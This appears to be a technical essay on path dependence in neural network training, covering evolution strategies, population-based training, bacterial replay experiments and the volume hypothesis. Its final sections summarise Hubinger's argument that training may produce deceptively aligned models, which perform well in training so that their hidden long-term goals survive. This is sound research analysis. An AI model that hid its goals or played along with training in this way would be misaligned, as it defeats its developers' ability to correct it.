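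### Fading interventions and growing differences between seeds

Random drift doesn't simply reverse what a model learned earlier. Hoy and colleagues analyse a simple loss surface on which a weight's distance from its best value after T steps is

hᵀ × (starting distance) + accumulated noise

Here the superscript T is a power, and h depends on the curvature. In a curved direction, h is below 1, so the starting position gradually stops mattering, as in gradient descent. In a flat direction, h equals 1. Gradient descent leaves the weight where earlier training put it, while ES keeps the weight's average position there but adds more and more noise.

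The noise in any single direction is small. In Hoy and colleagues' first task, GRPO moved the model one unit. 100 subsequent ES steps would move it only about 0.0014 units along that direction, far too little to undo what GRPO taught it. The risk comes from noise in billions of other directions, some of which the learned behaviour also depends on. This fits the GSM8K scores of the Llama model in Ba and colleagues' study, which answered 77.7% of questions correctly before training, 84.7% after GRPO alone and 84.1% after GRPO followed by ES. The ES stage may have contributed some of that gain, since ES alone reached 81.6%.

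Drift should therefore reduce one kind of path dependence and increase another. If a developer corrects a model early and then trains it further with ES, noise may gradually weaken the correction, so it has less influence on the final model. Each perturbation seed also adds different noise, so repeated runs grow further apart. Under GRPO, more of the early correction should survive, and runs that share it should remain more alike in whatever the later reward doesn't affect.

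So far, only the growing difference between seeds has direct support, because the Countdown scores of Hoy and colleagues' three ES runs moved further apart. Testing whether the effect of an early correction fades would require one group of runs with the correction and one without, all continued with ES under different seeds. If the account is right, the average difference between the groups should shrink while the spread within each group grows. A population of separate networks could lose an early correction more abruptly if a lineage that never had it took over the population early.

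## Selection, chance and history in populations

An early correction lasts in a population only if the networks that carry it leave descendants. Genetic algorithms and population-based training keep separate lineages, so a good variant can die out by chance and a useless one can spread to every member. This can't happen in SGD or ES, which each follow a single set of weights. Chance in selection therefore adds a source of path dependence to the starting weights and the noise in training.

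### How often does a better variant take over?

Genetic drift is random change in how common a variant is. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) derives the probability of fixation. Let N be the population size, x the share of members that carry the variant, and s its advantage, so that s = 0.01 means 1% more offspring on average. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, the closest match to a network, the change in x per generation has mean sx(1 − x) and variance x(1 − x)/N.

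Let u(x) be the chance of fixation from share x. Averaged over what might happen in the next generation, this chance must stay the same, which gives

sx(1 − x) u′ + ½ [x(1 − x)/N] u″ = 0

The factor x(1 − x) cancels. Since u must be 0 when nobody carries the variant and 1 when everybody does, the solution is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A new variant starts in one member, so x = 1/N and its chance of fixation is

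(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

As s approaches zero, this becomes 1/N. The table gives the chance for several population sizes.

| Population size | 1% worse | Neutral | 1% better | 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.9% | 21.0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1% | 2.3% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.1% | 2.0% | 18.1% |

In a population of 10, chance matters far more than a 1% advantage or disadvantage. In a population of 1,000, harmful variants almost never take over, but a 1% improvement still disappears about 98% of the time, because it is most likely to be lost while only a few members carry it. But a larger population produces more mutants, so the same improvement arises more often.

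Kimura also showed that a variant whose advantage changes randomly between generations may disappear even from a large population. This could matter for networks that face a different batch of tasks in each generation.

### What truncation selection changes

Kimura assumed a constant advantage and small changes from one generation to the next. Both assumptions fail under truncation selection, the usual rule in simple genetic algorithms, in which only the top-ranked members become parents. If the top 20 of 100 networks become parents, and each of the 100 offspring has a parent picked at random from those 20, each parent leaves five offspring on average and the other 80 networks leave none.

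If scores are exact, a variant that always ranks first has about five copies after one generation and 25 after two, and it fills the population after three. Its main risk is that it is never chosen as a parent in the first generation, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. It therefore takes over more than 99% of the time. This holds whether its score is ahead by 10% or by 0.01%, because its expected number of offspring depends on its rank and not on the size of its lead.

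Errors in scoring make chance matter again. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation ten times the variant's lead, the variant reaches the top 20 about 23% of the time, compared with 20% for its rivals. The chance that its descendants eventually take over the population is between 5% and 6%. Truncation also removes founders' lineages quickly. If the scores were pure noise, all 100 networks would typically descend from a single founder within about 40 generations, compared with about 200 if every member could be a parent.

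The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues also differs from Kimura's model in other ways. It copies the best network unchanged into the next generation, which protects that network from loss as long as the score is reliable. It adds noise to the other offspring, so they inherit no variant intact, and many new variants compete at once. Fixation in such a population therefore means that all its members descend from one ancestor, not that they share a particular setting of the weights.

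### Population-based training: one founder and a greedy schedule

Population-based training can use truncation selection too, with members in the bottom 20% copying random members of the top 20%. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* traced the family trees of two populations, one of image generators and one of Atari-playing agents. In both, every final member descended from the same initial network. This was bound to happen eventually, because each member copies only one other, so the number of initial networks with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. Several large families lasted for a long time before one replaced the others.

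Luck as well as skill helped families spread. In the reinforcement learning experiments, some agents happened to explore their environment well, and copying quickly passed their discoveries on to others. The researchers regard this as a benefit, since every member gains from one member's discovery. Copying also lets a chance event in one network shape the whole population.

Forty-five final networks descended from one founder count as one sample of starting weights. If they all generalise in the same way, they may have inherited the similarity, and only separate populations can show how much the outcome varies. The forking test also implies that members should lie in the same basin if their last common ancestor had already passed the stable point.

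The researchers found that populations of 10 or fewer tended to produce more variable and worse results, which they attribute to greedy selection with too little diversity. They repeated each Atari experiment three times. The table gives the best agent's score on one game, Amidar, with population-based training and with the same number of agents trained separately.

| Population size | Trained separately | Population-based training |
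|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,742 ± 174 | 1,511 ± 400 |
| 20 | 1,645 ± 158 | 2,454 ± 160 |
| 40 | 1,947 ± 80 | 2,752 ± 81 |
| 80 | 2,055 ± 113 | 3,018 ± 269 |

Larger populations clearly scored better, but they weren't always more consistent. With 80 agents, population-based training had the larger spread on three of the four games, even relative to the average score. Three repeats are too few to tell whether copying makes runs more or less alike.

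Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) provide better evidence in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, with 50 networks per population and five repeats. The learning rate was the only hyperparameter that varied. Lowering it gives an immediate gain in accuracy, but good schedules keep it high for much of the run. The algorithm compared networks every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes through the data, so it favoured networks that had lowered their rate too soon.

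| Method | Best validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy after replaying the schedule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned schedule | 80.49 ± 0.13 | 76.60 ± 0.16 |
| Population-based training | 75.78 ± 0.78 | 71.69 ± 0.71 |
| Faster improvement rate version | 80.59 ± 0.31 | 76.51 ± 0.34 |

Greedy selection lowered test accuracy by almost five points compared with the hand-tuned schedule, and results varied about six times as much between repeats. For the last column, Dalibard and Jaderberg took the schedule behind each best result and trained a new network on it from scratch. The new networks did almost as badly as the originals, which had averaged 70.91% on the test images. The harm therefore came from the learning-rate schedule that selection had chosen, rather than from a founding network that happened to be poor.

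The remedy divides the population into groups. One group still selects networks for current accuracy, while the others select for how quickly networks improve when trained with the next group's settings. A network can therefore survive a period of lower accuracy if it is likely to do better later. With this change, the method nearly matched the hand-tuned schedule. This suggests that a population's tendency to lock in early choices depends partly on whether selection is based on current or expected later accuracy.

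### Replaying evolution to separate adaptation, chance and history

To learn whether a winning lineage would win again, an experimenter has to restart evolution from the same point many times, because a family tree shows only which lineage won. These replay experiments can measure the three factors that *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) describes as jointly producing evolutionary change: adaptation through selection, chance through random variation, and history through inheritance.

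The standard design takes several founders with different pasts, starts a few identical populations from each, and lets them all evolve in the same new environment. Adaptation is the change in the average over all the populations. Chance is the variance between populations with the same founder, after subtracting measurement error. History is the variance between founders, but the founders' averages also contain some chance. With three populations per founder,

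history = variance of founder averages − (variance between sister populations)/3

Without this correction, a purely random process would appear to have some history.

Travisano and co-workers (1995) applied the design to bacteria in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. They took one genotype from each of 12 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from each genotype, 36 in all, and grew them on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The populations reached similar fitness whatever their ancestry. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended much more on history and chance. Training runs of neural networks also seem to differ most in properties that training doesn't directly constrain.

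Wagenaar and Adami (2004) used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and earn rewards for performing computations. Populations that had adapted to one environment adapted quickly to another, but their history still had a significant effect on fitness. History mattered more when the two environments were similar than when they were very different. In both cases the organisms soon lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment didn't reward.

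A later experiment with digital organisms also varied how long the populations had spent in the first environment. When the old and new environments overlapped, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did in the populations that had spent the longest in the first environment. When the environments favoured different traits, adaptation had a larger effect than even a long history. In both cases, genome length depended mostly on history and chance.

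More history can also make outcomes more predictable. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes work by Yedid and Bell in which digital organisms with no prior evolutionary history evolved into a wide variety of well-adapted forms, even in a very simple environment. Replays started from later points in their history were more likely to reach particular end states. Inspecting a run partway through would then be more informative the later it was done, as the high path-dependence view expects, even though separate runs from the start ended differently.

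### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

In the best-known replay experiment, researchers investigated why a rare ability evolved only once. In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory founded 12 populations from one clone of *E. coli*. Every day, the lab moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that can later be revived. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Just before generation 31,500, cells in one population began to use it.

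Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations. The ability might need a single, extremely rare mutation, in which case cells revived from any generation should be equally likely to acquire it. Or it might depend on earlier mutations, in which case only cells from later generations should have a realistic chance.

The replays favoured the second explanation. Blount reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the ancestor, or among 9 trillion from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) report in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that, across all the replays, 13 of the 270 clones tested produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 clones came from generation 20,000 or later.

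The ancestor might still have been able to produce mutants, but very rarely. Blount and colleagues put the upper limit on its mutation rate at 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. At that rate, 8.4 trillion cells would produce about three mutants on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%.

Lineage mattered as well as age. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches. Citrate users evolved from 2 of 55 clones from the first branch, 2 of 97 from the second and 8 of 37 from the third, where the ability had originally evolved. Blount and colleagues infer at least two preparatory mutations, one before the branches separated and another in the third branch.

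They also found that a duplicated stretch of DNA had switched the ability on by placing a silent gene for importing citrate next to a control region that is active when oxygen is present. When they put many copies of this arrangement into different clones, the ancestor and the clones from the first two branches grew poorly on citrate, which supports the view that the genetic background affects how well the change works.

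A single copy gave a clone from the third branch an advantage of only 1.0%. According to Kimura's formula, a new variant with that advantage in a very large population would die out about 98% of the time, though the daily transfers change the exact figure. The outcome therefore depended on the right history, on a rare mutation and on the survival of that mutation's first few carriers.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that citrate use had evolved in only one of the 12 populations after 30 years. But microbiologists have since obtained mutants with equivalent genetic changes by selecting *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate. Changing the form of selection can therefore make a highly path-dependent outcome much easier to repeat.

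### What carries over to evolved networks

The replay design is easier to apply to networks than to bacteria, because a researcher can rebuild any ancestor of a network from seed lists like those Such and colleagues kept. The researcher could take ancestors from several generations of several runs, restart each with ten new mutation seeds, and compare the final networks on unfamiliar inputs. The effect of history would be measured by how much the results differ between ancestors, and the effect of chance by how much they differ between restarts of the same ancestor. If some ability evolved only from later ancestors, the researcher could search their lineage for the step that made it possible.

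The biological argument for contingency should also apply to neural networks. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) points out that later changes can't depend on earlier ones if every mutation has the same effect whatever came before it. Biologists call the interaction between mutations epistasis, and it is common in neural networks because they multiply weights together. In the two-weight network with target w₁w₂ = 1, a small increase in w₁ from near zero helps if w₂ is positive and harms if w₂ is negative. A lineage's earlier mutations therefore determine which later ones selection will favour.

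As with networks, how repeatable evolution looks also depends on the level of comparison. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find that laboratory replays often repeat the same outcome if researchers define it broadly, for example as changes in the same gene rather than the same mutation. Similarly, Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks shared features but encoded them differently. Blount and colleagues also find that selection becomes less able to make lineages converge as differences between them accumulate.

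The numbers from biology do not transfer to neural networks. A bacterium usually inherits its parent's genome with few or no changes, while a simple genetic algorithm alters every weight of nearly every offspring. Lenski's populations reach about 500 million cells a day, compared with 1,000 networks in the algorithm of Such and colleagues, so chance can have a larger effect on the networks. The search for citrate users covered about 40 trillion cells, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. A genetic algorithm with 1,000 networks would test only a billion networks in a million generations. An ability as rare as citrate use would almost certainly not appear in any run, so the runs would seem to agree.

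### Evolved and SGD-trained networks that draw the same picture

Evolving in a population may also affect how a network represents what it has learned. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same image but have very different histories. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One set evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred new ones from the networks behind them. Nobody set a target in advance, and visitors could continue from earlier visitors' images. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks with SGD to reproduce the finished images.

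The evolved and SGD-trained networks produced nearly identical outputs but differed internally. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the SGD-trained network caused distortions that did not correspond to any meaningful part of the picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that SGD tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network builds the same information separately in several places, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

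This is a striking contrast between learners, but it can't be credited to evolution alone, because several things differed at once:

- The goal was open-ended for the evolved networks, while SGD had a fixed picture to copy.
- The encoding differed, since the evolved networks began small and gained units and connections over time, whereas SGD adjusted the weights of a complete network from the start.
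- Selection depended on human taste in one case and on pixel error in the other. People may have preferred images whose variations made sense, which would favour networks with well-separated parts.

The comparison also reveals little about path dependence within either method. Each Picbreeder lineage happened only once, and the famous images survived while many more were abandoned. Visitors starting again from the same ancestor might never reach a skull, or might reach one produced by a tangled network.

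Two further experiments would narrow down the cause. Training a network with SGD on each image in the skull's ancestry, in order, would keep the gradient but add the history. Evolving networks towards the finished skull by pixel error would keep mutation and selection but remove the open-ended goal. Researchers would have to compare the resulting networks by changing weights or units, because the final images would look the same. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can produce the same behaviour under normal observation and still respond differently to an intervention.

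## Whether the architecture decides the outcome whatever the optimiser

The Picbreeder comparison suggests that how a network learns can have a lasting effect on it. The volume hypothesis implies that this effect should usually be small. It holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that reaches a low loss would find a network that generalises well, and path dependence would be low for gradients, evolution and local rules alike.

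### The argument from volume

Small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when a network has many weights. If one region is 1% wider than another along each of a million weights, its volume is larger by a factor of about 10⁴³²¹. The argument for low path dependence needs three premises:

- Regions of low loss differ in volume by many orders of magnitude.
- Optimisers end in each region about as often as its volume would predict.
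- The property of interest, such as accuracy on new inputs, goes with volume.

For the architecture to decide the outcome, one kind of solution must also fill most of the low-loss volume. If two kinds each fill half of it, runs will split equally between them, even if the optimiser samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume.

The simplest way to sample by volume is to draw all the weights at random and keep the network only if it fits the training set S. For any function f that fits, the chance of ending with it is

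P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the share of random weight settings that compute the function f, and P(S) is the share that fit the training set S. If f fits S, its Bayesian posterior probability is P(f)/P(S).

A standard result connects P(f) with generalisation without mentioning the optimiser. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses it to argue that a flexible model generalises well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, which the architecture can supply. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

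true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P(f) can be any weighting of functions fixed before training, and volume is one choice. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰ has a true error at most 3.6 percentage points above its training error. For a function with P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the margin is 34 points. But the bound covers only inputs from the same source as the training data. Two networks with large volumes could still respond differently to inputs from other sources, which is where path dependence matters most.

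### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD samples by volume. They trained the same network design a million times to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped once the network fitted them all. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. To estimate P(f | S), they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random sampling exactly only for infinitely wide networks.

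SGD averaged 1.88% test error and the simulated random sampling 1.61%. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under each method. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although P(f | S) varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude across all the functions that fitted the training data. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

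This is good evidence for the first two premises on simple tasks, but weaker evidence that the runs produced the same model. With two possible labels, two runs can disagree about an image only if one of them is wrong. Runs with an average error of 1.88% must therefore agree on at least 96 of the 100 images on average, however they were trained. Runs can agree like this on a standard test and still use different strategies, as McCoy and colleagues found with BERT.

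### Guessing the weights

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the same image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods, and all the networks generalised far better than a linear model. These results had already suggested that the choice of optimiser was less important than expected.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and proposed the volume hypothesis. Their guess-and-check method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly. They used it on LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, which had to distinguish two kinds of image after seeing 2 to 32 examples. LeNet was flexible enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks generalised about as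 well as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss, corrected for the size of the weights.

According to the slides for the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without the restriction to networks with similar losses, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Guess-and-check becomes impractical as the training set grows. Labelling images by coin flips would fit 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion tries. For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search, which tries random changes to the best network so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. According to the slides, these tests do not directly support the volume hypothesis, presumably because both methods search outwards from a starting point rather than sampling the whole space. The tests are more relevant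 to evolutionary training than guess-and-check is, because a genetic algorithm also makes random changes to its best networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the match between guess-and-check and SGD to a poor choice of starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 give LeNet large outputs, so its loss is already tiny once it classifies every training image correctly, and SGD almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The change in starting weights didn't affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change which class it predicts.

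Peleg and Hein also used SGD to continue training networks found by guess-and-check, which improved almost all of them even though they already fitted the data. Making the networks wider helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either harmed SGD or had no effect on it, so they attribute that harm to the architecture. With so few examples, SGD evidently finds solutions that are rare among those that fit the data.

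### What changes with more training data

Other researchers measured volume with methods from statistical physics and reached a more favourable conclusion. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) found that the most common kind of zero-error solution had very high test accuracy when a small network learned to separate points on spirals. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied networks with up to a million weights, and its 2026 journal version reports that high-volume solutions generally outperformed those found by SGD, particularly in narrow networks.

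Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the conflict was due to the amount of training data. They studied image classifiers in which every weight is either −1 or +1, so that volume becomes a count of weight settings. To estimate the counts, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a move with probability

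min(1, g(current combination) / g(proposed combination))

Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest walks took nearly four weeks.

The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of the three networks, which had about 76,000 weights. Sampling by volume would almost always produce a network with accuracy close to that in the third column.

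| Images | Training examples | Most common accuracy among networks that fit (%) | Full-batch gradient descent (%) | SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

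Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data, which would reconcile the earlier results. They compared 12 combinations of three networks, two image sets and two gradient methods. The advantage shrank in all 12 when the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four.

The trend depends partly on how one measures the gap, because accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%. In the digit rows of the table, with 30 examples, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments show that volume predicts accuracy better with more data, but not that the optimiser stops mattering. They used at most 600 examples, and it is unclear how far results for two-valued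 weights apply to ordinary networks.

Accuracy also clustered more tightly around its most common value as the training set grew. Scores should therefore vary less between runs with more training data, for any learner that samples by volume.

Pakman and colleagues criticise volume as a basic explanation because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training data. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks with random weights to compute simple functions. Simplicity bias also comes up in debates about the goals that models learn.

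Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, add that training on more data changes which regions are large. A network trained on a large dataset also fits any small subset of it. But among the networks that fit the subset, it can lie in a much smaller region than a network trained on the subset alone. So small regions can contain good solutions, which a learner that always chose the largest region would miss.

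### When a large region is out of reach

Good solutions may fill most of the low-loss space and still be too far from the starting point for gradient descent to reach. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its loss is zero when that weight is between 0 and 1 or between 10 and 110. Among random guesses with zero loss, 99% would fall in the larger region, but gradient descent from just below 0 would always end in the smaller one.

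Grokking may be a real example. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), gradient-based optimisers can get trapped in solutions that generalise badly, even though solutions that generalise well have much more volume. The paper compares this to a liquid that cools too fast to crystallise and becomes a glass. An experimental optimiser based on the Wang–Landau method avoided the long delay before generalisation.

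Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. The strong version holds that training samples every low-loss parameter setting in proportion to its Bayesian probability. They consider this unrealistic. In a bowl-shaped basin, gradient descent quickly pulls runs together along the steep directions but leaves them spread out along the flat ones, so it doesn't sample settings within the basin in those proportions. The weaker version requires only that runs end in each basin in proportion to its total volume.

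The weaker version relies on random starting weights to spread runs across basins without bias, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. So even if the hypothesis held for pretraining, fine-tuned models might not end in the largest basins.

Scherlis and Belrose also found some support for the link between volume and generalisation. They trained an image classifier with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The network still fitted its training data but generalised worse, and it ended in a region with a smaller estimated volume than a normally trained network. The experiment also shows that a deliberate change to training can lead SGD to a small region.

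### Useful models near pretrained weights

Guessing a language model from scratch is hopeless. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, with a probability of one in 10³⁶⁰˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰. Near pretrained weights the odds are very different. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured the density of better models around a pretrained one, defined as

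density(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

where θ is the list of pretrained weights, ε is Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.001 per weight and m is the required improvement. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size.

They then used random guessing as a training method, called RandOpt. It creates up to several thousand randomly perturbed copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on the training questions and has them vote on each new answer. For models with up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or outperformed ES, GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning method, with the same amount of training computation. The comparison favours RandOpt, because the standard GRPO and PPO models gave only one answer per question. On the Countdown puzzle, taking a vote over 50 answers from each model raised the accuracy of ES, GRPO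 and PPO to about 79%. RandOpt did substantially worse with only its best copy than with 50.

Part of the improvement was superficial. On school mathematics, a 3-billion-weight model gained 19.0 percentage points from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points from correctly answering questions it had previously got wrong. RandOpt also failed on models without pretraining and on a very small pretrained one.

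Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, nearby weights gave almost the same useless predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, nearby weights continued a test line in many different ways, and some of them fitted it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the model was already so good that trying nearby weights couldn't improve it. Varied pretraining therefore seems to put useful alternatives near a model's weights.

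This is the best evidence that the choice of learner matters little for the score on a fine-tuning task, but it also suggests that models with equal scores can perform differently on other tasks. When Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks, the copies that did well on one task often did badly on others, and this specialisation grew with model size. Two searches could therefore find equally good puzzle solvers with quite different abilities in chemistry or programming, so volume here predicts the trained score but not the rest of the model's behaviour.

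The rising density may also explain why Ba and colleagues found that ES needs fewer perturbations per step in larger models. If improvements make up more of the neighbourhood, a smaller sample is enough to find some.

### Why ES samples by volume only near its start

By the random-walk formula, ES changes the weights that don't affect the reward as if it had added Gaussian noise with standard deviation α√(T/N) to their starting values all at once. After 120 steps with Qiu and colleagues' settings, this standard deviation reaches 0.001, the noise scale in Gan and Isola's density measurements. In directions that do affect the reward, the updates tend to keep the model where it scores well. The final weights of an ES run should therefore resemble a random draw from the high-scoring part of the neighbourhood around the starting weights.

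The smoothed objective adds to the resemblance. If every model gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the mean reward of the perturbed copies estimates the share of the surrounding volume that successful models occupy. ES therefore moves towards regions where successful models are more common.

Theory also suggests that ES could come closer than SGD to sampling its neighbourhood according to the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that noisy gradient descent would sample from this posterior if its noise had the right strength and were constant and equal in all directions. SGD's noise tends to be stronger in steep directions, whereas the noise in ES updates is nearly equal in all directions. ES would still only approximate posterior sampling, because it standardises its rewards and runs for a limited time.

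None of this applies to weight space as a whole. The random walk's distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so going ten times as far as Hoy and colleagues' models did in 400 steps would take 40,000 steps. Their 400 steps also combined only 12,000 random perturbations in a space of 4 billion dimensions. Each run is more like a single sample from the neighbourhood than a search of it, and a large region beyond a wide barrier would not affect where the run ends.

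Researchers could test this account by adding noise of scale α√(T/N) to a pretrained model many times, keeping the copies that score well on the training task, and measuring how much those copies differ on abilities that the reward does not measure. If the account is right, ES runs with different seeds should differ on those abilities by about the same amount.

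## What the high and low path-dependence accounts predict about goals

ES runs with equal scores can produce models that differ in abilities the reward doesn't measure, and the models might also differ in their goals. A model's goal here means the outcome its choices tend to bring about across many situations. Alignment researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later.

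In his 2022 talk, Hubinger argued that ordinary gradient descent training of very capable models is likely to produce deceptive alignment whether path dependence is high or low. Nobody seems to have tested the argument on other training methods, so most of what follows about them is inferred from the form of their updates.

### When the path matters

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are so hard and varied that a model can do well only by understanding what its designers want. He describes an agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game level because the coin was always there. Designers can make that shortcut fail by moving the coin, and he imagines them making similar changes until no shortcut works.

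Three kinds of model would then score equally well. The first has the intended goal. The second aims to find out what the designers want and do it. The third, a deceptively aligned model, has some other long-term goal and does what training rewards so that training won't change that goal.

If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how much each small change improves performance and on how many changes each route needs. Hubinger's route to deceptive alignment has five steps:

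1. Early in training, the model picks up proxy goals, such as reaching the right-hand edge, and starts to learn how the world works.
2. Training improves the proxies and the knowledge together, because improving either one alone brings diminishing returns. The model therefore learns about its own training before its proxies are accurate.
3. The model now knows more about what training rewards than its goals reflect, so any change that connects this knowledge to its actions brings a large gain.
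4. A simple change of this kind is to extend a proxy's time horizon, from coins in this episode to coins for ever. The model then has a reason to score well now and collect its coins later.
5. From then on, every long-term goal earns the same reward, so the gradient no longer changes the goal. Hubinger describes the proxies as having "crystallized", though he allows that regularisation (an extra pressure on the weights, such as weight decay) could still alter them.

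The other two routes are longer. To end up with the intended goal, a model would need almost perfect proxies before it learned about its training. A model that aims at whatever its designers want must identify those wishes correctly, and training has to fix each mistake separately. Hubinger compares this second model to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, and so picks the wrong mother if a human raises it.

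Hubinger makes an exception for simple training targets such as text prediction. A model might adopt such a target as its goal directly, so he guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deception.

### When only the end point matters

If path dependence is low, the order of events during training has little effect on the result, so what matters is which kind of model training favours overall. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. All three kinds of model need similar knowledge and a similar procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the objective.

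A complicated intended goal takes longer to describe than a long-term desire for gold coins, and a model with that desire can infer at runtime which behavior training rewards. Deceptively aligned models are also more numerous, because almost any long-term goal can motivate the deception.

Favouring models that use little computation counts against deceptively aligned models, because they must reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should play along with training. Hubinger gives this less weight because, in a translation experiment, the smallest models that fitted the training data generalised worst, which suggests to him that developers will avoid favouring such models.

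Hubinger concludes that deceptive alignment is the likely default under both high and low path dependence, but he doesn't know how strongly training favours it. If training favours it by 10 bits, about one run in 1,000 would avoid it, assuming the runs sample models independently. Developers might be able to select that strongly, but a gap of 10,000 bits would require a very different training process. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence. He treats the two cases as ends of a range and expects real models to be messier than either.

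### Objections to the argument

A commenter on the talk asked why low path dependence should stop the step-by-step analysis from being useful. Another replied that training could go through all five steps and still move on to a different kind of model. That reply is right if training runs long enough for its history to stop mattering. Developers usually stop earlier, so analyzing the path can still help predict the model they deploy.

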